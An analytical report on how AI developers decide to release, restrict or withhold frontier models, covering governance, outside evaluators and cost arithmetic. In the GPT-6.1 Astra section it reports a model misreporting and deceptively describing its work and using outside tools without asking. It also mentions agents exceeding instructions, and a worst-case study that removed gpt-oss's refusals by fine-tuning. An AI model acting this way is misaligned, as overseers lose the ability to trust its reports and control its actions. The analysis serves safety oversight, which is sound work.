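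Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some of these grounds are reasonable, since few companies would give outside assessors unrestricted access to the weights of their best model. But the company being assessed decides when the grounds apply, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it is withholding information for security or to avoid embarrassment.

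Apollo negotiated some protection against this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Such an explanation won't reveal what OpenAI withheld, but readers can use it to judge how much to trust the conclusions.

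Anthropic's redactions have caused a similar problem. For its November study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which was separate from the embedded programme, METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that the company supplied between mid-August and late October. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help others improve their models faster. The same conflict would arise with a biology finding, where the details that would convince a sceptical reader may also help an attacker.

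### The executive who wants the launch also decides

The most obvious criticism of these arrangements is that the chief executive who decides whether a model is too dangerous to sell is also responsible for revenue, launch dates and keeping up with competitors. Anthropic was preparing for its stock market debut in November, possibly the largest ever, so a badly timed delay could have been expensive. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test that claim.

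Who decides matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold. An executive who hopes to launch will probably find the reassuring interpretation more persuasive, even when acting in good faith. If the evidence clearly showed that a variant was harmless or catastrophic, it would hardly matter who decided.

Outsiders sometimes interpret the same threshold differently. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. She may be wrong, since Anthropic's definition is complicated and has changed several times. But under the policy, the executives decide whether the threshold has been crossed, and her interpretation has no formal weight.

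There are good reasons to let an executive decide anyway. Testers look for harm, so they may give little thought to the patients, students or security teams who would benefit from a better model. A committee that is blamed for harmful releases but not for withholding useful models will tend to withhold too many. When one named person decides, it is also clear who is responsible.

Executives sometimes stop or delay launches, as they did at both companies in 2026. This is some evidence that the conflict of interest doesn't always determine their decisions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because companies announce their pauses but rarely disclose that they launched a model over an adviser's objection.

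### What can hold the executive back

A board can help only if it hears about the problem in time. OpenAI's board can reverse a release, but by then users may already have dangerous answers. Directors also depend heavily on executives for their information. An easy improvement would be to let the advisers send any objection straight to the board's safety committee, and to delay the launch a few days to allow a reply. The directors would need to review only the models on which the best-informed people disagree.

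Anthropic must commission a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A new ability in biology or cyberattacks wouldn't trigger the requirement, however serious it was. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review on any subject the reports cover, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

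Even then, reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could therefore appear 37 days after the board received the report, and longer after the executives approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report. For a variant on hold, asking an embedded evaluator for a short opinion immediately would be better than waiting for a polished review of the next Risk Report.

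Reviewers can have conflicts of interest as well. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial stake in the company, and individual reviewers who have a financial stake in it or close personal ties to anyone there. It also says reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access and computing credits. It still needs their cooperation to do its job, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

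The independence of the commercial evaluators is easier to question. Accenture, which helps businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. These are reasons for an evaluator to disclose its commercial ties alongside its findings, and for a developer to get a second opinion from someone without such ties, though neither fact shows that an evaluator would hide a bad result.

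Employees may know about a bad decision before any outsider does. At Anthropic, they can report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to send it to a board member. The board receives a summary every quarter and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

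OpenAI lets employees raise concerns about violations of its framework or how the company applies it. They can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A tester could use this to find out whether the final recommendation left out their warning.

These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. But an executive may follow every step of the policy and still approve a launch because they read ambiguous evidence too optimistically. A separate route for disagreeing with a decision, with the same protection from retaliation, would help.

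Staff also have to believe the protection is real. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired have criticised its embedded assessments, saying the rules make it easy for the company to hide things. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason for the firings was that the researchers shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He doesn't claim to know whether OpenAI was justified, but he worries that the firings will discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. That seems likely even if OpenAI had good reasons, because colleagues can see the firings more easily than the evidence behind them.

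The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could strengthen several of these checks. Donald Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

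A board committee would be a bigger change for companies that don't have one than for OpenAI, which does. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty. The auditor and the committee could affect a release review if they learned of a disputed variant before launch and the committee could stop it. If they only examined the company's controls once a year, the chief executive would decide on most variants much as before.

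### Who does what

The table covers OpenAI's 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's 2025 update, and the embedded evaluators in place by the end of November 2026.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Internal teams, with outside testers for some models | Internal specialists, with outside testers for some models | Internal teams |
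| Challenges them | Safety Advisory Group; embedded evaluators, on alignment and monitoring only | Colleagues; METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Corporate governance body |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if marginal risk is central | Corporate governance body |
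| Is informed | Safety and Security Committee; employees who ask for a summary | Board and trust, after the decision; at least 200 employees | Government authorities, if the risk is material and unmitigated |

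## Choosing between release, restricted release and withholding

By the time executives have to decide, they usually know roughly what the variant can do, which safeguards are ready and which of their advisers disagree. They still need a rule for deciding. Developers use four, often more than one at once: adding safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, adding them when they can't rule out that it has, judging the overall risk, and comparing the model with what rivals already offer. These rules can lead to different decisions on the same evidence.

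### Safeguards at a threshold

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats all three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It gave each model its own safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

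A developer can therefore normally still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it has to do more work first. The developer chose the threshold before it knew which model would cross it or how much a delay would cost, so it can't easily explain away an inconvenient result. But the threshold only determines when safeguards are necessary. Somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is "sufficiently" small.

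A developer also has to define the next threshold before a model reaches it. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth safety level, by the time a model reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. But that policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. The omission matters because Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, and outsiders can check that conclusion only if the company has stated in advance which results would count against it.

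Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list. A variant can become worse in a way unrelated to uplift, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, and no threshold for biology or cyber attack will detect that change.

### "We cannot rule it out"

When tests are ambiguous, developers sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they can show that it hasn't. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in 2025. In a statement archived by ConductAtlas, the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen "a precautionary approach". Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

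The precautionary rule sensibly requires developers to show that a model doesn't need added safeguards. If they had to add safeguards only after proving danger, they would have an incentive to test badly, because a weak test is likely to miss the danger. Under this rule, a weak test isn't enough to clear the model, so the developer must run a better one or accept the safeguards.

The weakness of labelling models "High as a precaution" is that the label stops distinguishing between them. Once models do better than experts on the exam questions, a developer can hardly ever rule out that a new model has reached the lower threshold, so every new model gets the same label. If the predecessor already had this label, the variant will too, and it may get the same safeguards even if it is far more dangerous. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the old safeguards are strong enough for the variant's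 new behaviour, even when the label hasn't changed.

The rule also doesn't determine whether to release the model. Anthropic chose the safeguards for Opus 4 after finding that it couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3 but could rule out that it needed ASL-4. This method works only while the developer can rule out the higher level with some confidence, which had become much harder by the time of Mythos 5.

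### An overall judgement of risk

Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied mainly on a general assessment, which it sets out in its Risk Reports. Capability thresholds are still part of the assessment, but the executives base their decision on the whole argument, including who might misuse the model and how well the safeguards work.

An overall judgement is attractive because it can include things that no threshold covers. One model might come close to three thresholds without reaching any, and another might have weaker safeguards than its predecessor. A reviewer judging the whole might well hold back both models, even though applying the thresholds one by one would give no reason to object to either.

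But outsiders find it much harder to tell whether the decision followed from the evidence. Anyone can see when a company breaks a promise to add certain safeguards at a certain score, whereas a company that promises to judge the risk carefully can defend almost any decision, and two honest people with the same evidence may disagree. The outcome therefore depends more on who is judging than it does under the other rules, and at Anthropic the judges include the chief executive.

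### Comparison with what rivals offer

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also acknowledge publicly that it is lowering its requirements, judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

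These conditions stop OpenAI from copying the least careful developer, but they still allow its safeguards to weaken gradually. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempted misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The only real obstacle would be that OpenAI itself must judge that overall risk hasn't meaningfully increased.

Anthropic's clause covers whether to go ahead at all. It lets the company cite marginal risk as a reason to go ahead if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve.

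Under both clauses, the developer responds to what its rivals do. Amodei thinks that rivals also respond to the developer. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he's right, withholding a dangerous model can prevent more harm than a marginal risk analysis would show, since it may lead other developers to hold back too.

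There is some evidence that a company's safety practices can influence its rivals. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, although OpenAI's version turned out to be narrower. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company could therefore use its belief in this influence to justify releasing a powerful model to stay in the lead. A reviewer who hears this argument should ask which rival is expected to change its behaviour, and how anyone would know if it did.

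### How small the chance of danger has to be

An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that delaying a variant costs 1 unit, counting both the company's lost revenue and what users lose by going without it. Releasing the variant costs 500 units if it is truly dangerous and nothing if it isn't. Safeguards remove 90% of the harm, leaving 50 units. If p is the chance that the variant is dangerous, release has a lower expected cost than delay when

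- with safeguards: 50 × p < 1, so p < 2%
- without safeguards: 500 × p < 1, so p < 0.2%

The developer has to be more than 98% sure that the model is harmless before releasing it with safeguards, and more than 99.8% sure before releasing it without them. A reviewer who calls serious danger "unlikely" hasn't settled whether to release the model or with what safeguards, because people use that word for a 20% chance as well as a 1% chance.

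(The p here is the chance that the model is dangerous at all. It isn't the share of test runs with a dangerous answer. A developer could be certain that a model is dangerous even though it gives a useful answer to only one request in a hundred.)

A figure of 500 is plausible. If the delay costs $1 billion, 500 units is $500 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the result depends on how severe harm is defined. An incident with losses of $1 billion would count as only 1 unit, and the same calculation would never favour a delay. Some legal thresholds are about that low. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Washington in 2026. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or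 seriously injured. Few people would accept 50 deaths because a delay would have cost more, so a simple comparison of costs can't be the whole rule.

The arithmetic also explains why developers use "cannot rule it out" as a reason to add safeguards but rarely as a reason to withhold a model. Suppose the safeguards lose 0.1 units of benefit by blocking some harmless questions. They prevent 450 units of harm if the model is dangerous, so they are worth having once p exceeds 0.1 ÷ 450, or about 0.02%. That threshold is so low that "cannot rule it out" is nearly the right test. Delay becomes the better choice only when p reaches about 1.8% (slightly below 2%, because the safeguards now reduce the benefit of release). Between those two figures, the developer should release with safeguards.

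The quality of the safeguards affects the result more than most arguments about p. If the safeguards remove 99% of the harm instead of 90%, the limit rises from 2% to 20%. If they remove only 70%, it falls to about 0.7%. A more capable model needs better safeguards. If the possible harm doubles to 1,000 units, they have to remove 95% of it to keep the limit at 2%.

The calculation so far assumes that a delay removes the danger entirely, because the developer either repairs the model or shows it to be harmless. If the extra time would remove only half of the remaining harm, delay prevents 25 units instead of 50, and release is the better choice up to a 4% chance that the model is dangerous. A team that has already waited two months should consider only what a third month would add.

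Besides full release and delay, a developer can release the model to a small group of vetted users. Suppose this causes a loss of 0.5 units, since most customers have to wait, and cuts the remaining harm from 50 units to 5. Restricted release is then better than full release when 0.5 + 5p is less than 50p, which is when p is above about 1.1%. It is better than delay when 0.5 + 5p is less than 1, which is when p is below 10%. This wide range may help explain why developers chose restricted release for some of their most capable models in 2026.

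### The four rules applied to one variant

Now suppose p is 3%, the variant's test scores fall just short of the threshold, and a rival's model would cause 80% of the same harm anyway.

| Rule | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Release without added safeguards | 15 |
| Cannot rule it out | Release with safeguards | 1.5 |
| Overall risk | Delay | 1 |
| Comparison with rivals | Release with safeguards | 1.5, of which the variant adds 0.3 |

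The threshold does worst because the developer treats a near miss as a clean result. The last two rules differ over whether a company should count harm that would have happened anyway, not over the evidence. The company that compares itself with rivals is behaving sensibly by its own count of 0.3, but a rival that reasons the same way will also keep its model on sale.

Restricted release would carry a loss of 0.65, which is less than the loss from the delay, but none of the first three rules leads to it unless someone lists it as an option. It's worth requiring the people who run the review to estimate the loss from all three outcomes, even roughly, before anyone argues for one.

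### Why developers don't publish such sums

Developers don't publish this kind of calculation when they release a model, probably because nobody knows p and a published figure would look much more exact than the judgement behind it. Two experienced specialists could look at the same test results and estimate p at 0.5% and 5%, which fall on opposite sides of the limit.

The figures would also be dangerous for the company. Plaintiffs could use a document against it in court if the document showed that executives had accepted a 1% chance of mass death to avoid losing a month's revenue. An honest estimate of how much misuse the safeguards stop could also help attackers choose the weakest product.

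Perhaps the most awkward question is whose losses the units represent. The company bears much of the loss from a delay, but people outside it would bear nearly all of the harm from an attack. An executive who counts only what the company might have to pay could put the harm at 20 units instead of 500, which would raise the limit with safeguards from 2% to 50%. Publishing the calculation would show which number the company used.

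Companies do disclose the downsides of caution in words. In a prospectus filed in October 2026 and quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Investors have a legal right to be told about these downsides, but the people at risk from a release have no equivalent document.

A rough private version can still help. If the reviewers each write down a range for p and for the effect of the safeguards, they can see whether they disagree about the model or about the classifiers. More testing of the model won't settle a disagreement about the classifiers.

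### Released with added safeguards: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter safety standard, after the result of a small trial fell too close to the limit to clear the model. The standard added classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, discussed with *TIME* the possibility that a user might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and said, "Our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (quoted in Obsolete).

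Anthropic said this on the day it launched the model, and the launch was consistent with the precautionary rule. The company had not confirmed the danger but could not rule it out, and it believed the new safeguards reduced the risk enough. It released Sonnet 4, the smaller model in the same family, under the ordinary standard.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitors that check conversations for biological content, and then offered the product to paying customers.

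For both models, the decision depended more on the safeguards than on the capability finding. A developer that can't say whether a model is dangerous can still measure and improve the quality of its classifiers. The danger is that the developer gets used to relying on safeguards. A safeguard that was adequate for a model that might help a novice may be inadequate for a later model that clearly does, even though both models can carry the same label.

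### Released to a few users first: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. This head start is the strongest argument for restricted release in cybersecurity, where the same ability helps attackers and defenders, and defenders who have it first can permanently remove some of the flaws attackers would exploit. A head start helps less in biology, because defenders can't fix human vulnerability to disease in a few weeks.

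Limiting the number of users helps only if the limits hold. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A developer that plans a restricted release therefore has to examine its partners' security along with its own. In the invented example, the restriction cut the harm from 50 units to 5. If determined attackers can get in through a partner, the true figure might be closer to 50, and the developer would be paying for a restriction that does very little. (The option also exists only while the developer controls the weights.)

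Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. He has an interest in presenting the decision as a sacrifice, and nobody outside the company can check the estimate. It is still plausible. Mathur reports his view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so a four-month hold could use up most of a lead.

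Anthropic ended the hold in June by splitting the product, offering Fable 5 for general use with strict safeguards and keeping looser ones for Mythos 5. This can be better than setting the same limits for everyone, since a hospital's security team and an anonymous new account don't pose the same risk. But the release review then has to cover two products, because reviewers can infer little about one set of safeguards from a finding about the other.

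The restriction on GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber attack. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

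A few days with a small group can reveal a broken classifier or a jailbreak that works immediately, but not much about patient attackers, who may need weeks to get past the safeguards. The more important restriction was on what the model would do for each user. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. Astra's general release was closer to Opus 4's than to Mythos Preview's, because almost everyone got the model and the safeguards had to block access to its most dangerous abilities.

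OpenAI's decision also shows that a finding of Critical capability doesn't by itself keep a model from the public for long. OpenAI released Astra 48 hours after announcing the finding, though a reader of the 2025 framework might have expected its highest threshold to cause a much longer delay. The quick release wasn't necessarily careless, since OpenAI had been working on the safeguards since at least early August. But OpenAI itself judged those safeguards sufficient, and the Critical finding didn't change who made that judgement.

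### Withheld: GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions and at telling users truthfully what it had done. Judging by the public explanation, it was no better at helping attackers.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work. Press accounts based on *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting are harsher. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned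 to external tools or services without asking, even when this could be unsafe.

"Deceptive" and "inaccurate about its own work" may describe the same test results. A model might wrongly report a task as finished because it lost track of what it had done, or because reporting success had earned it rewards in training. The two causes could need different remedies, and only the second would suggest that the model might also hide things from its monitors. Jain's quoted remarks contain no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or which explanation fits better.

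Alongside the regression, GPT-6.1 Astra improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, giving up less often when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between the two. An agent has to push past some obstacles to be useful, but if it never stops, it will eventually treat a permission as another obstacle.

None of the rules about uplift would have stopped this release. The predecessor had already reached the Critical threshold, so a new finding of Critical would have added nothing. The existing safeguards were mostly directed at people who misuse the model, so they are much less useful when an honest user asks for something harmless and the agent exceeds its authority. Restricting the release to vetted customers wouldn't have solved the problem, because the model would have given them the same false reports about its work. Withholding is therefore a more natural response to this kind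 of failure than to a dangerous answer about biology.

Cancelling the release also cost OpenAI relatively little, because it discarded only one variant and kept the base model, the most expensive part of the work. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and then apply more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour.

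News reports described the decision differently. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called it a delay, while other outlets wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, so "withheld" seems right. The decision was separate from the training pause OpenAI had announced the week before, after agents exceeded their instructions and visited government websites.

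OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises better professional documents, stronger computer use and lower costs. Customers went without roughly these benefits in the meantime, and most would probably accept a seven-week wait if the alternative was an agent that misreports its work.

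*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on GPT-6.2's loss of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted the boundaries of what the model refuses and then released it, whereas it had withheld GPT-6.1 over a different regression. It may have treated the two models differently because it knew how to move a refusal boundary but still had to find out why GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority.

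Anyone judging the second release should look for the results of both GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. Comparing GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6.1, which was withheld, would set a very low standard, because GPT-6.2 could be clearly better than that model and still be worse than the one customers already had.

### Paused: Anthropic's general releases in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that the company had found its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models. The pause delayed some launches and would last until the classifiers improved.

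The same essay describes a more widely reported decision to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Several reports conflate the two decisions. Johnson describes a six-week delay to the public release of the latest model, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the training delay as a pause in release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguish between them. Amodei also mentioned a third measure, limiting the use of one model inside the company.

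| What Anthropic held back | Reason | When the hold ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | When the classifiers are good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Further testing; stronger monitoring and controls | After that work; use was limited meanwhile |
| Pretraining of the next model | Better protection of the weights; better alignment | January, or later if progress is too slow |

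The models in the first row already exist, and the risk is that users will misuse them. Anthropic hasn't trained the model in the third row yet, so nobody can misuse it. The release pause has no end date, but a reader who confuses the two cases would conclude that it ends in January. Protecting weights from thieves would not allow the releases to resume, because it does nothing to improve a misuse classifier.

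Of all the decisions described here, the release pause depended most clearly on safeguards. Anthropic had found that its protection was too weak for the models it was about to sell, but it hadn't announced that a model had crossed a new threshold. In the invented example, the developer's estimate of p can stay at 1% while its estimate of the safeguards' effectiveness falls from 90% to 70%. The limit then drops from 2% to about 0.7%, which is below p, so the release no longer makes sense.

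It's less clear which models the pause affected. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay appeared, and said Fable 5.2's less restrictive safeguards were no less robust. That claim is compatible with the essay if the new standard applies only to stronger models. Still, it would be reasonable to ask Anthropic whether it had learned something about its classifiers since November 9 and, if so, whether the finding also applies to the models already on sale.

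Tech Trenches is sceptical of the whole announcement. It mainly questions the training delay, for which Anthropic is the only source of both the original date and the new one. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month. The blogger thinks the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but argues that the products that mattered for the season's sales all arrived on time. Shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay. That might mean investors expected the delays to cost little, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

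Much of this criticism applies to the release pause too. Anthropic sets the standard for the classifiers and judges whether they meet it, and it hasn't published figures for the standard or the classifiers' performance. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause delayed a finished product or covered models Anthropic wasn't ready to sell. METR, SecureBio and Accenture have people inside Anthropic who could find out. If Anthropic gave them the standard now, before it knows how the improved classifiers will score, they could later confirm that it hadn't lowered the standard to end the pause.

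## Models whose weights will be published

Anthropic could pause its general releases in November 2026 because its models run on servers it controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without classifiers, account checks or monitoring. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models needs only 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have.

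### What the review has to judge

People who have the weights can also retrain the model, and training away its refusals takes little computing power. Refusals still stop casual users, and companies that build products on the model rely on them, but reviewers can't count on them to stop an attacker.

Once a model's weights are published, attackers can remove its refusals. If the variant has the same knowledge as an already published predecessor and only refuses less, publishing it therefore adds little risk. If it has new knowledge, restoring its refusals won't make it safe to publish. Reviewers should therefore rely mainly on evidence from copies of both models that hardly ever refuse.

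The review also has to leave a safety margin for tools and training methods developed after release. Testers can only use those that exist at the time, whereas attackers can keep the weights for years and apply better ones. A hosted model also becomes more dangerous as these methods improve, but its developer can tighten the safeguards or retire it.

In the invented example used earlier, losing the safeguards lowers the highest acceptable chance of danger from 2% to 0.2% and makes delay more valuable. Suppose that hosting the model only on the developer's own servers for a few months would halve the possible harm, because the developer might discover the danger and cancel publication. That prevents 250 units of harm if the model is dangerous, so a delay with a downside of 1 unit is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 0.4%, compared with 4% when the safeguards work. This is a strong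 reason to host a model first and publish its weights later, if at all.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing", not to safety, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. In July he postponed the release again, without setting a new date, to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he explained in a post quoted by Silicon UK. OpenAI published the weights on August 5.

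Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. Their team at OpenAI therefore made an altered version themselves, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

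OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a budget of perhaps a few million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained one copy on biology and web browsing, and another on puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI didn't release either copy.

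In one biology test, the released model scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the altered copy beat the human expert baseline. A reviewer who tested only the released model would have recorded the safest possible score.

The altered copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one internal biology test and scored lower than o3 on the others. On four other tests, from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model.

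In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The altered copy scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and none of the models tested could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. This is less reassuring than a lack of cybersecurity knowledge would be, because better agent software might compensate for some of these weaknesses after the weights are published.

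OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either field, even with robust fine-tuning. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also states that publication would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

### How firm the conclusion was

The argument that the altered model was below High relied heavily on o3, which OpenAI had already placed below that threshold. But o3 was close to the threshold. METR noted in its October 2025 review of the fine-tuning method that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except one on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI had also begun treating another model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss.

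METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't disclose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the altered model came to them. This matters more than it would for a hosted model, because OpenAI could add safeguards to one if it later found the thresholds were too high.

The lead gpt-oss held over other open models narrowed during the review. SecureBio found that the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out and were competitive with it in OpenAI's follow-up tests. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance. But OpenAI hadn't maliciously fine-tuned the rivals, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could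 already do with them.

Some possibilities remained untested. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on the missing documents might make it more capable. However, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini even though OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data, so the reduction seems to have offered little protection. METR also notes that its review excluded actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result for anyone to develop further.

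OpenAI let outsiders influence the process, within limits. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It published its reasons for declining the other three urgent ones. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, saying that drafts are confidential.

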